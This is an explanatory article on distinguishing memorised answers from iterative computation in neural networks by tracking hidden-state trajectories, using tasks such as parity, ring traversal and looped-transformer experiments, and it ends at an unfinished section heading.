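# Telling Memorised Answers from Step-by-Step Computation by Tracking a Neural Network's Hidden States

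## What it means for a network to look up an answer or to compute it

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers called internal activations. A correct output does not show whether the network stored the answer during training or worked it out through a series of internal steps. The difference matters most on problems that training never covered. Researchers try to tell which happened by recording the activations as they change and by interfering with them.

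The parity of a string of bits can be looked up or computed. Parity is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number, so 1011 has parity 1 and 1100 has parity 0. Looking it up requires a table that lists the parity of every string. Computing it requires only a running bit that starts at 0 and flips at every 1 in the string. On 1011 the running bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, and its last value is the answer. The table needs 16 entries for strings of four bits, 1,024 for strings of ten, and about 18 billion billion for strings of 64, while the running bit needs two values and one rule at any length. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, called parity trivial for a network that reads the bits one by one, since it only has to flip an internal switch, and hard for a shallow network that receives the whole string at once.

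The same network can use both solutions at different times. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network to give the parity of all bit strings up to length ten and mapped its internal states during training. At first the map was a tree with a separate state for every string, which is equivalent to the lookup table. Later the states merged into a finite set, and the network then gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 bits. Both arrangements give the right answers on the training strings.

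### The basic terms

A *hidden state* is the vector (ordered list) of a network's internal activations at a given step. A *step* is a unit of time that the researcher chooses to suit the network. The sequence of the network's hidden states on one problem is its *trajectory*.

*Lookup* means producing an answer using a stored association from input to answer, with no intermediate result. An *intermediate result* is a value that a step-by-step solution must produce before the final answer, such as the running bit after three of four symbols. An *iterative procedure* applies an update repeatedly, each time using the previous result. A *shortcut* is a rule that gets many answers right from surface features of the input, without storing each answer or working through the steps.

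Evidence that a network is computing has to come from what its hidden states contain and whether later steps depend on those contents. A trajectory alone is not evidence. The parity network moved to a new state at every symbol even while it was only storing strings, because each symbol took it one branch further along its tree.

### What counts as time

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time. For each symbol $x_t$, the same function $f$ combines the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ with that symbol to give the new hidden state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. It is natural to count each input symbol as one step, but Graves's networks can run several updates on one symbol before moving on, so for them each update counts as a step.

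Transformers, the networks behind current language models, hold one vector for each position in the input, and each layer updates all of those vectors together. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before answering, and one pass through the block is a step. The whole input is present from the first loop, so the network doesn't have to process the symbols in order. In a parity experiment in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), the network must give the answer for a string of $n$ bits after $n$ loops, but no earlier loop has a partial parity as its target. The network therefore has enough loops to keep a running parity bit, but the task doesn't require it to.

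A latent reasoning model feeds hidden vectors back to itself where another model would write words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called Coconut, which takes the last hidden state at one position and uses it directly as the next input. Each vector fed back is a step, and the model can do a lot of computation within one step because it includes a full pass through all the layers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as $h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t)$ and $e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$, where $F$ is the transformer, $x$ is the question, and $g$ is a function that prepares the hidden state for use as input. Because $x$ is an input at every step, a model can go back to the question and ignore its own earlier vectors.

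A model that writes out its reasoning also feeds its output back, but it first turns the hidden state into a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each generated token is one step. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the capacity of a token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960 bits, so the text carries only a small fraction of what the state could hold. The model can also use activations saved from earlier tokens, in addition to the current hidden state. Many tokens only keep the sentence fluent, as Hao and colleagues note, and one step of an argument may take dozens of tokens.

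An ordinary transformer has no loop, but its layers run in order, so they can be treated as time steps to a limited extent. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) observe in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer with as many layers as there are input symbols could imitate a recurrent network by making one state change per layer. But each layer has its own weights, so the network would have to learn the same update separately in every layer. The number of layers is also fixed, and usually far smaller than the length of the input, so the number of steps cannot grow with the problem.

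Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, found that the layers of an ordinary transformer can behave quite differently from the loops of a looped model. They gave networks a shuffled list of the links in a ring of 16 nodes and asked which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. In a looped model with a block of four layers and eight loops, the nodes along a four-hop route became readable one after another, a few layers apart. In an ordinary 32-layer model that also solved the task, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and the whole route then became readable between layers 26 and 30.

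### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Here, a value such as the running bit is "readable" if a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find that value, can recover it from a hidden state. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The logit lens needs no extra training. It applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state to show what the model would answer at that point. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and warned that it brings out only some of the information in the state.

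In activation patching, researchers save a hidden state from a run on one input, write it over the corresponding state in a run on another input, and see whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a recipe. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" replaces the corresponding state in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the state carried the information that separates the two prompts.

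### What each explanation predicts

| | Lookup | Shortcut | Iterative procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed as problems grow | No increase | Little or no increase | Increase with the length of the procedure |
| Intermediate results | None needed | Possibly other quantities, such as a count | Present, in the order the procedure needs them |
| Effect of swapping in a state from another run midway | None, or a jump to the other run's stored answer | The answer follows whatever feature the state carries | The remaining steps continue from the new value |
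| Longer problems | Failure beyond the stored cases | Success while the feature stays in its familiar range | Success, given enough steps |

The first row has a complication, because some computation doesn't process the items one at a time. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how convergence time grows with input length. Convergence time in these experiments is the number of loops after which the decoded answer stops changing. A flat line points to a shortcut, and a stored answer would look the same. Growth in proportion to length points to a procedure that takes the items one at a time, and logarithmic growth points to a parallel scan. For parity, a scan combines neighbouring bits in pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so it handles 64 bits in six rounds. This counts as computation because each round uses the results of the last, but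 the intermediate results are the parities of blocks, so a researcher who looked only for the running bit could miss it. In Graves's experiments with strings of up to 64 bits, the number of updates in the more successful networks grew roughly in line with the number of bits.

A probe can read an intermediate result that the network never uses, so finding one is limited evidence that the network computed its answer step by step. Aswal and colleagues compared latent reasoning models with control models that had no recurrence and found similar readable values in the controls.

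Parity also shows what should happen when researchers change a network's state partway through a run. The strings 1011 and 1101 both have parity 1, but after two symbols the running bit is 1 for the first string and 0 for the second. If a network carries this bit and researchers copy it from the second run into the first, the first run flips the bit twice over its last two symbols and answers 0, which is wrong for both strings. A network that had stored the answers to the two complete strings would not be expected to answer 0. However, a recurrent network that stores strings as a tree would also answer 0, because swapping its whole state moves it to the branch for 1111, where the stored answer is 0. The test therefore has to use strings longer than any in the tree.

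Sesodia and colleagues tried such swaps on their ring task. When the two runs shared a ring and differed only in the starting node, the looped model completed the walk that the copied state came from. This is consistent with an iterative procedure, but it would also happen if the copied state already contained the other run's answer. A stricter version used two different rings, so that the correct continuation combined both walks. This swap worked in only one of five trained models.

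Longer problems distinguish lookup from computation most clearly, provided the network runs for enough loops. Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers to track four objects through a series of rearrangements. With about eight loops, roughly the number allowed in training for a series of 32, one group of small models averaged 69% accuracy. With 16 loops, it averaged 97%. An experimenter who stopped at eight might have mistaken the errors for the limits of a lookup table. More loops did not always help, however, and accuracy fell back to 78% at 48 loops.

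### Cases between the two

Liu and colleagues show how a single transformer layer can solve parity without updating a running bit. Attention adds up the ones in parallel, and the rest of the layer converts the count to 0 or 1. Their trained models seemed to do something similar. The models were trained on at most a million of the $2^{100}$ possible strings of length 100, so they could not have memorised every answer, yet the best runs scored above 99% on new strings from the same distribution. Accuracy dropped when the proportion of ones moved away from the even mix used in training, and dropped sharply on longer strings. This is probably because the models converted the count to parity with a small lookup table, which had gaps at counts that were rare or absent in training.

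A high score on new strings thus rules out a complete table but not the shortcut. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) makes the general point that accuracy alone cannot distinguish multi-step computation from shortcuts. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length, and such a solution can be correct on every string. Much of the machine-learning literature reserves the word for misleading regularities in the training data. The counting network is a shortcut in the first sense, and also in the second when its table has gaps.

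A network may also pack several steps into one. When Sesodia and colleagues allowed only four loops for an eight-hop route, the looped model made several hops within a single loop and still reached the destination. Liang and Pan found another kind of compression in CODI, a latent reasoning model. The task was to repeatedly multiply a running value by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. The intermediate values were readable in the hidden vectors when there were two or three such operations, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two values were readable.

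Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic, which discards information. For instance, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the earlier history no longer affects the answer. When a prime number replaces 50, every nonzero input preserves the differences between earlier values. In that setting, CODI's accuracy fell and the readable values faded or vanished. Intermediate results can therefore be missing because the task did not require them.

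In some procedures, each step is itself a lookup. Even the running bit works this way, because its update rule is a table with four entries, one for each combination of bit value and symbol. A network could also store the parity of all 1,024 ten-bit patterns and work through 100 bits in ten steps. Graves suspected this kind of chunking when a penalty on computing time pushed networks towards fewer updates. In a related task with chains of logic gates, error rates for the networks with the least computing time rose abruptly after five gates, and Graves suggested that five might be the most that a network could learn as a single composite operation. Lookup and computation are therefore two ends of a scale, and a network's place on it depends on how much of the problem each stored piece covers and whether the pieces feed into one another.

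Psychologists drew the same contrast for children's arithmetic, where a child either recalls a sum or counts it out on fingers. *A Small Math Model* recasts one account of this, Strategy Choice Theory, as a small neural network in which finger-counting comes and goes as recall improves. The parity network changed in the opposite direction, from storing answers to computing them. Children also use both methods in the same period, recalling the sums they are confident of and counting the rest. A network that did the same would give different test results on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

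## Setting up a test that can tell the two apart

A researcher has to know what the network trained on to tell familiar problems from unfamiliar ones, and what the intermediate results should be to look for them. Ordinary text rarely provides either, so most experiments use artificial tasks, in which a short program generates the problems and calculates every intermediate result.

### Four tasks with known intermediate results

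In *streaming parity*, the network reads a string one bit at a time and outputs the parity of the bits read so far. For 0110, the outputs are 0, 1, 0, 0. Van Rossem and Saxe describe the ideal solution as a machine with two states, one for each parity.

In *permutation traversal*, the ring task that Sesodia and colleagues used, a permutation $\pi$ sends each of $N$ nodes to another node, and the links form one closed ring. The network receives the links in shuffled order, and the correct answer after $H$ hops from node $s$ is $\pi^H(s)$. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from node 3 lead to node 9, with intermediate results 11, 6 and 2.

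The multiply-and-add task that Liang and Pan gave to CODI is called *polynomial iteration*. The running value starts at $s_1 = x_1$ and then follows

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + b \pmod m,$$

where "mod $m$" means keeping the remainder after division by $m$. With their usual settings of $m = 50$ and $b = 1$, the inputs 4, 9 and 3 give 4, then 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, then 37 × 3 + 1 = 112, which leaves 12. The intermediate result is 37. Since some multiplications modulo 50 erase earlier values, a researcher who wants every input to matter should choose a prime $m$ and leave out zeros. A zero resets the running value to $b$ whatever came before.

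In *graph reachability*, the network must decide whether a path of one-way links leads from one point to another. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) uses a version in which the question names a starting point and two candidates, only one of which is reachable. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, D→E and F→G, and the candidates are E and G. One hop from A reaches B and C, two hops reach D, and three reach E. These sets of points are the intermediate results.

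A question may have more than one correct procedure, each with its own intermediate results to look for. In the graph example, a network could search backwards from E through D and B to A. On a ring of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward end at the same node as four hops backward, and 15 hops forward at the same node as one backward. No question on that ring needs more than eight hops, so Sesodia and colleagues mostly examined hidden states on walks of up to eight. When they checked a looped model on 12-hop walks, it still made every forward hop in turn instead of taking the four hops back. They also trained networks on rings of 32 nodes, where the forward route is shorter for every walk of up to 15 hops.

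### Why a full table does not fit

We can judge whether a network could have stored all the answers by counting the possible questions. If we fix one node in a ring of 16, we can arrange the other 15 after it in 15! ways, which gives about 1.3 trillion rings. With 16 starting nodes and 15 hop counts, each ring allows 240 questions, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ in all. Each answer is one of 16 nodes and takes four bits to store, so a table of all the answers needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ bits.

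One of the looped models that solved this task has 3.22 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that transformers can store 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At the higher figure, the looped model could hold about 11.6 million bits, or 2.9 million answers, roughly one in every 100 million.

Earlier work estimated that a network can store about two bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that previous studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little to find the real limit. The table wouldn't fit under any estimate, because a 32-bit parameter can hold at most 32 bits, and even at that capacity the table is about 12 million times too large.

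Training also included too few questions to fill such a table. It ran for 100,000 steps, each with 120 rings and five questions per ring, for a total of 60 million questions. That is about one in every five million possible questions. The chance that a newly drawn test ring had appeared in training was less than 1 in 100,000.

Smaller tasks do not rule out memorisation in this way. Polynomial iteration with three inputs and $m = 50$ has only 125,000 questions, whose answers would fit in about 200,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. There are only 2,046 bit strings of length one to ten, and van Rossem and Saxe's network had 10,000 recurrent weights connecting its 100 units, so it had ample room for the tree of stored strings that it first formed.

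A network that cannot store a full table of answers may still be able to use a shortcut. The answers follow a rule, and a network that exploits any part of it needs far less room than the calculation suggests, because the calculation treats the answers as unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues found that small transformers could store more facts when some of the facts followed from others. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of modest width can imitate any finite-state machine, such as the two-state parity machine, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input length. A similar method works on the ring. Joining each link to the next gives links two hops long, and repeating this gives links of four hops and then eight. The network can therefore answer an eight-hop question in three rounds without having to visit the seven nodes in between.

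The way researchers present questions can create cruder shortcuts. In the ring experiments, the five questions about a ring shared a hop count and sometimes a starting node. A network that copied earlier answers would have scored about 36% on the accuracy measure used during training, while one that always named the same node would have scored about 6%. Sesodia and colleagues therefore required 80% accuracy at every hop count and scored the finished models on the first question about each ring, when there was no earlier answer to copy.

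A shortcut can also supply only part of an answer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes language models that track a series of rearrangements. Some of these models use a parallel shortcut to work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and use a longer procedure to find the rest of the answer.

### Harder problems than any in training

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, gave an early demonstration that a network can solve harder problems by running for longer. Their main task was prefix sums modulo two, where the network receives a whole bit string and returns the running parity at every position, so 1011 becomes 1101. They trained networks on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of 40 and 44 bits. The recurrent networks applied one block of four layers repeatedly, while the feed-forward networks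 used the same kinds of layers with separate weights in each block.

Recurrent networks with nine to eleven iterations solved only 25% to 35% of the 40-bit strings. When the researchers allowed more iterations, without further training, accuracy on the longer strings rose above 90%. Feed-forward networks of up to 528 layers also learned the 32-bit strings, but the very deep ones scored at best 53% at 40 bits and 27% at 44. Similarly, networks trained on small mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger ones, and over 70% when given five more. The gains on chess puzzles were modest.

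Schwarzschild and colleagues also looked at the output after each iteration. In their example, a recurrent network settled the early bits of a 40-bit string first and the last bits only in its eleventh and final iteration. They compared this to a simple program that moves along the string. However, each layer combined only neighbouring positions, so information could travel at most four positions per iteration. Because the last bit depends on the first, 39 positions away, any correct network of this design would have to settle it late. The gain from extra iterations is better evidence of a reusable procedure. Greater reach doesn't explain that gain, because feed-forward networks with the same reach as 16 iterations did far worse.

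In 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers on the same 32-bit strings. In four training runs that allowed one loop per bit, every network was perfect at 32 bits. At 128 bits, one network got 100% of strings entirely right and another got 96%, while the other two got none right even at 64 bits. All four failed at 256 bits.

Success on problems longer than those in training rules out a table of the training answers and any shortcut that works only at the training lengths. It doesn't show whether the network takes the items one at a time or combines them in parallel. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network with a real procedure may run out of steps or handle unfamiliar positions badly. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a network trained on graph paths of one to five hops was perfect up to eight hops when it had enough steps, and fell to chance at ten. It had already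 solved paths longer than any in training, so a missing table entry doesn't explain the collapse well. The network could pass information across at most one link per step, and with one step too few it fell to chance on paths it could otherwise solve.

### Networks to compare against

An untrained copy of a network has the same layers but random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the input, so a probe may read values from them that the network never learned to calculate. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared probes on a trained network that designs molecules with probes on an untrained copy. For drug-likeness, the probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy. For every other property, the two scores were within 0.036 of each other. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had changed something that the probes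 did not detect.

The problem extends beyond probes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained and random transformers when a program describes their internal features and tests the descriptions. On the ring task, by contrast, probes on an untrained looped model stayed within 0.008 of chance. Training must therefore have made the nodes readable, although this doesn't show that the model uses them to reach its answer.

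A comparison with a non-recurrent network tests whether reusing the same weights affects the score. If the non-recurrent network does equally well, the score is no evidence for recurrence, though the two networks may still work differently inside. If it fails, the cause may be its training settings. An ordinary 32-layer transformer failed the ring task in all five runs at one learning rate (the setting for how much each training step changes the weights), but solved it in four of five at a lower rate.

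Latent reasoning models need a further control because they have extra positions in which to compute and also feed their own states back. To separate the two effects, researchers give another model the same number of extra positions but fill them with learned tokens that carry nothing over from earlier steps. Aswal and colleagues did this with ProsQA, a graph task. Their control model scored 95.4%, against 98.0% for Coconut, which feeds its states back. The control also reproduced a pattern that earlier work had taken as a sign of step-by-step search. Feedback was therefore not needed to produce the pattern, and it added little to the score.

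ProsQA may be too easy to need the steps, since *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that Coconut can solve it without any reasoning tokens. The gap was wider on arithmetic word problems, at 26.4% for blank steps and 35.7% for Coconut. This suggests that feedback helps on those problems, but it doesn't show what information the feedback carries.

Blank steps may also help a model. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that adding meaningless filler tokens could improve language models' answers to factual questions and mathematics problems. Measuring this benefit requires a third model that answers immediately. Cheng and Zhang included both controls and trained all their models on paths of three to six hops. Within that range, the model with blank steps performed almost as well as the latent reasoning models, but it did clearly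 worse on paths of seven to twelve hops.

### Surface features and luck

Cheng and Zhang designed their graphs to contain no useful surface clues, but the correct candidate still tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. To see which models relied on this difference, they made pairs of graphs with the same correct path and moved one or two other links to point at either the correct or the wrong candidate. The change strongly affected the accuracy of the model that answered at once and the one with blank steps, but had much less effect on the latent reasoning models. It barely affected a model that wrote out its reasoning, but that model relied on a different clue, the number of links around the first point on the path. Reversing a feature can thus expose a shortcut, but passing the test only shows that a network doesn't rely on that particular feature.

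Results also depend on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers to perfect accuracy on problems of the lengths used in training. Among networks that differed only in their seed, accuracy on longer problems ranged from 10% to 95%. Sesodia and colleagues found that even the same seed could give a different result on another type of graphics processor. One successful run shows that a training recipe can produce a network that handles longer problems. Finding out how often it does takes several runs, and one failed run doesn't prove that the recipe can't work.

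### When the training data is unknown

Outsiders usually cannot tell which problems a large language model trained on, and these may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for memorised answers by editing the questions. They used 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and three models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each model and language, they kept the questions the model answered correctly at least once in ten attempts without writing any reasoning. These correct answers could come from memory or from computation in the hidden states.

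One edit changed a single number so that the original answer became wrong, but a model that had memorised that answer should still give it. The other edit reworded and reordered the question but kept its numbers and meaning, so the original answer remained correct. A model that depended on the memorised wording should fail on this version. The table gives some results, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

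| Language and model size | Old answer after number change: no reasoning | Old answer after number change: written reasoning | Correct after rewording: no reasoning | Correct after rewording: written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 7 | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| English, 14 | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| English, 32 | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Swahili, 7 | 52% | 19% | 45% | 35% |
| Swahili, 32 | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

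Liu, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised some answers but mostly worked them out afresh. They may have overstated the memorisation, because about 10% of the number changes left the correct answer unchanged, so a model that repeated its original answer in those cases was right. Some of the errors after rewording may also be unrelated to the wording, since a question could enter the test if the model answered it correctly by luck in just one of ten attempts.

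The second half is less secure than it looks from the figures. The test with changed numbers records only whether the model repeated the old answer, so a model that gave a new but wrong answer counts as not having memorised. Rewording a question keeps every number the same, so a model that had stored an association between those numbers and the answer could still use it. A model could also pass both tests by using a shortcut. If it always multiplied the two largest numbers in a question, its answer would change when one of them changed and stay the same when only the wording changed, even though the model hadn't followed the problem.

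## Measuring how far the state moves and how many steps it needs

A model that uses a shortcut can still pass tests that check only its answers, so researchers also record how its hidden states change before the answer appears. The easiest things to record are how far the state moves at each step and how many steps it takes to stop moving.

### Update, distance and convergence time

Let $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_T$ be the hidden states on one problem, and let $\lVert v \rVert$ be the length of a vector $v$. The *relative update* is the length of a step as a fraction of the length of the state before it:

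$$r_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

The *distance to the final state* is

$$d_t = \lVert h_t - h_T \rVert.$$

This distance is always 0 at the last step, even if the state was still moving when the researcher ended the run. Running the network for extra steps helps check whether the state had stopped moving.

*Convergence time* is the number of steps after which the state, or the answer decoded from it, stops changing by more than a set threshold. For the state, it is the smallest $k$ for which $d_t$ stays below the threshold from step $k$ onwards. A researcher who wants to stop a run early doesn't yet know the final state and has to use $r_t$ instead. For the decoded answer, Zhang and colleagues use

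$$\tau(n,i) = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} = \hat{y}_i^{\,T} \text{ for all } t \ge k\},$$

where $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the answer at position $i$ after loop $t$ and $n$ is the length of the input. An answer that is right at loop 3, wrong at loop 4 and right from loop 5 onwards has a convergence time of 5. They apply the formula only to problems that the network solves, because a wrong answer can settle too.

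Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, divided text into stretches of 20 tokens and compared a recurrent language model's states at each position with its final states, at the twentieth. The states became similar to the final ones only late in the stretch, whether measured by cosine distance, Euclidean distance or canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotation and stretching.

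Some of this movement came from the text, since every step brought a new token. When Morcos and colleagues repeated the same input from an early point, the states were highly similar by canonical correlation analysis, but still not by the two simpler distances. A recurrent network's state can therefore move far just because its input keeps changing. The twentieth state was also only where the comparison stopped, not an answer the network had reached.

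### A lookup can be gradual

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. It starts at (0, 0) and ends at (3, 4), which stands for the answer. A network that has stored the answer and looks it up immediately gets there in one step. A network that follows a procedure passes through (1, 1) and (2, 3), which stand for two intermediate results. A third network has also stored the answer, but it halves the remaining distance at each step, so it passes through (1.5, 2) and (2.25, 3). The table gives the distance to (3, 4) after each step.

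| Step | Immediate lookup | Procedure | Gradual lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

A network can move gradually without computing anything, although the first two networks alone would suggest that gradual movement is a good sign of computation. The gradual lookup takes even longer than the procedure to reach its answer, but its states are all scaled-down copies of (3, 4), and none of them holds an intermediate result. Its straight path doesn't show that it is a lookup, because a running total can also move in a straight line.

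Hopfield networks are recurrent networks that store patterns as states in which they come to rest, and they retrieve these patterns gradually. Given a damaged copy of a pattern, each unit repeatedly switches on or off according to a weighted sum of the other units, until the network settles. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) describes this as relaxation to the closest stored memory. With the classic learning rule, a network can store about 0.14 random patterns per unit, or about 140 in a network of 1,000 units, according to *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025). Retrieval is iterative in form, since each update uses the result of the one before, but the intermediate states are partly repaired copies of the pattern, unlike a running parity bit, which is a value that the solution needs.

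Large movements can also mislead. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, measured relative updates in Sona, a looped language model with two blocks that each run four times. The eight updates were 0.26, 0.35, 0.40, 0.33, 0.29, 0.39, 0.52 and 0.41, so the state never came close to settling. The updates also pointed in largely different directions, as they might if each pass did different work.

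Sona gives each pass its own learned marker, so the researchers could repeat one pass eight times and compare the result with a run that went through the first four passes and then repeated the fourth. Using four different passes instead of one lowered the model's error by only 0.0079 nats (a unit of prediction error), while the full model beat a single pass by about 1.48 nats. Most of the movement within the first block therefore made almost no difference to the output. In Huginn, a larger looped language model, updates shrank from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 loops, and Dau and colleagues found that dropping the second half of the loops raised the error by less than 0.002 nats.

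### Choosing the threshold

The gradual lookup comes within 0.1 of its final state after six steps and within 0.01 after nine. The procedure takes three steps under either threshold because it reaches the answer exactly. Repeating the measurement with several thresholds is therefore useful. If the step count keeps rising as the threshold shrinks, the state is approaching its final state gradually, although a network that has finished a real computation may do the same.

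The decoded answer can stop changing long before the state does. If the only other possible answer is at (0, 0) and the network outputs whichever answer is closer to the state, the gradual lookup gives the right answer from its second step onwards, even though its state is still moving.

A threshold on the change in the model's output avoids counting such movement. In experiments with Huginn, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) stops looping on a token when the KL divergence between the next-token predictions from two successive loops falls below 0.0005. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

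Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, compared this rule with two others on a small language model, raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01. A rule based on the length of the step damaged predictions once the threshold passed 0.001. The KL rule preserved them but was slow, because the model had to decode an output after every loop. Their own rule measures how much one step differs from the previous one:

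$$a_t = \lVert (h_{t+1} - h_t) - (h_t - h_{t-1}) \rVert.$$

The model stops when $a_t$ is below the threshold twice in a row, so a single low value doesn't end the run. Raising the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds while preserving the predictions. The rule would be a poor test for computation, though, because a network that counts by moving the same distance in the same direction at every step has $a_t = 0$ throughout, and the rule would stop it in the middle of the count.

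*LoopFit* (2026), which adds loops to image generators, chooses a threshold by its effect on performance. Using 96 held-out puzzles per task, the researchers picked the value that needed the fewest passes while solving at most one puzzle fewer than a fixed schedule. They averaged only the largest tenth of the relative updates across the image, so that they would not miss changes in a few small patches. The same precaution makes sense for text, because if one position out of 32 has an update of 0.32 and the others have stopped, the average is only 0.01.

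### How convergence time grows with the problem

A gradual lookup and a procedure can both take six steps on a particular problem. A stronger test is whether the number of steps rises as problems get longer, as it should for a procedure but not for a lookup.

Graves saw growth of this kind in networks that learned to add numbers and could choose how many updates to make. In most of them, the number of updates rose roughly in line with the number of digits. In the networks with the heaviest penalty on computing time, it rose by about one per digit, as in written addition. But a learned stopping rule adds uncertainty because it may stop too early or too late. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore treats the trajectory and the decision to stop separately. In several settings, a simple threshold on the model's confidence worked at least as well as a learned rule.

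Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of loops and checking afterwards when the answers had settled. They trained about 170 looped transformers, mostly on group word problems. In one version, each symbol stands for one of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects, and at every position the network must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. A harder version uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Since every position has its own correct answer, they could see how much of the sequence the network had solved after each loop.

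They first tested the measurement on a parity task that revealed one bit per loop, so no network could finish early. As expected, convergence time rose by 1.00 loops per bit. The evidence is weaker for bounded solutions, where convergence time should stay flat as inputs get longer. Parity networks given a fixed 12 loops were meant to provide an example, but their convergence time still rose by about 0.4 loops per bit over the short range of lengths they could solve.

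In the main experiments, every network that learned the four-object or five-object task solved the positions from left to right at a nearly constant speed, even though the whole sequence was visible from the start and the network could in principle have used a parallel scan. The speed depended on how many loops training had allowed, as these results for four objects show.

| Loops allowed for $n$ symbols | Speed needed to finish | Measured speed (positions per loop) |
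|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

The networks thus learned a procedure just fast enough to finish. Across 23 networks, measured speed was almost exactly proportional to the speed required. But parity networks never went slower than about one position per loop, however much time they had, and five-object networks that needed a speed of four reached only about 2.5.

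The slope of convergence time is therefore a poor guide to how many operations a task needs. Networks that process the same task from left to right can take two loops per symbol or a quarter of a loop, depending on their training.

The small models mentioned earlier were trained with about $\log_2 n + 3$ loops, which would suit a parallel method, but they still worked from left to right at about two positions per loop. Eight loops were too few to reach the later positions, and the models did much better with 16. It is therefore unlikely that convergence time grew in proportion to length only because the number of loops did.

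The researchers also overwrote the state at single positions partway through a run. This never changed the answers at earlier positions. Later positions the network had already solved were also unaffected, but those it had not yet reached went wrong. The boundary between these two groups moved at the measured speed. The left-to-right pattern is therefore part of how these networks reach their answers, not just a result of how the researchers decoded them.

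Zhang and colleagues think the network uses a left-to-right procedure because it reuses the same weights in every loop, but their evidence for this is less direct. Networks of the same size with separate weights in each layer did worse on longer sequences and failed to learn the five-object task, which shows that reuse helps learning. They rely on earlier work by Liu and colleagues for the claim that ordinary transformers use a parallel method.

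Speed can also vary between inputs within one network. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* describes a model trained to follow a path of eight links in eight loops, with a target only for the final answer. The model advanced mostly one node per loop on some inputs and mostly two on others. An average of 1.5 would describe neither group, so researchers should plot convergence times for individual problems before averaging them.

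In the same experiments, models trained with a target at every loop learned to move one node at a time. When run for a ninth loop, they moved on to the next node. A test based on when the answer settles would give no convergence time for these models, even though they follow the path more literally than the others. Networks that cycle or keep moving need a different analysis.

### Scores based on where the run ends

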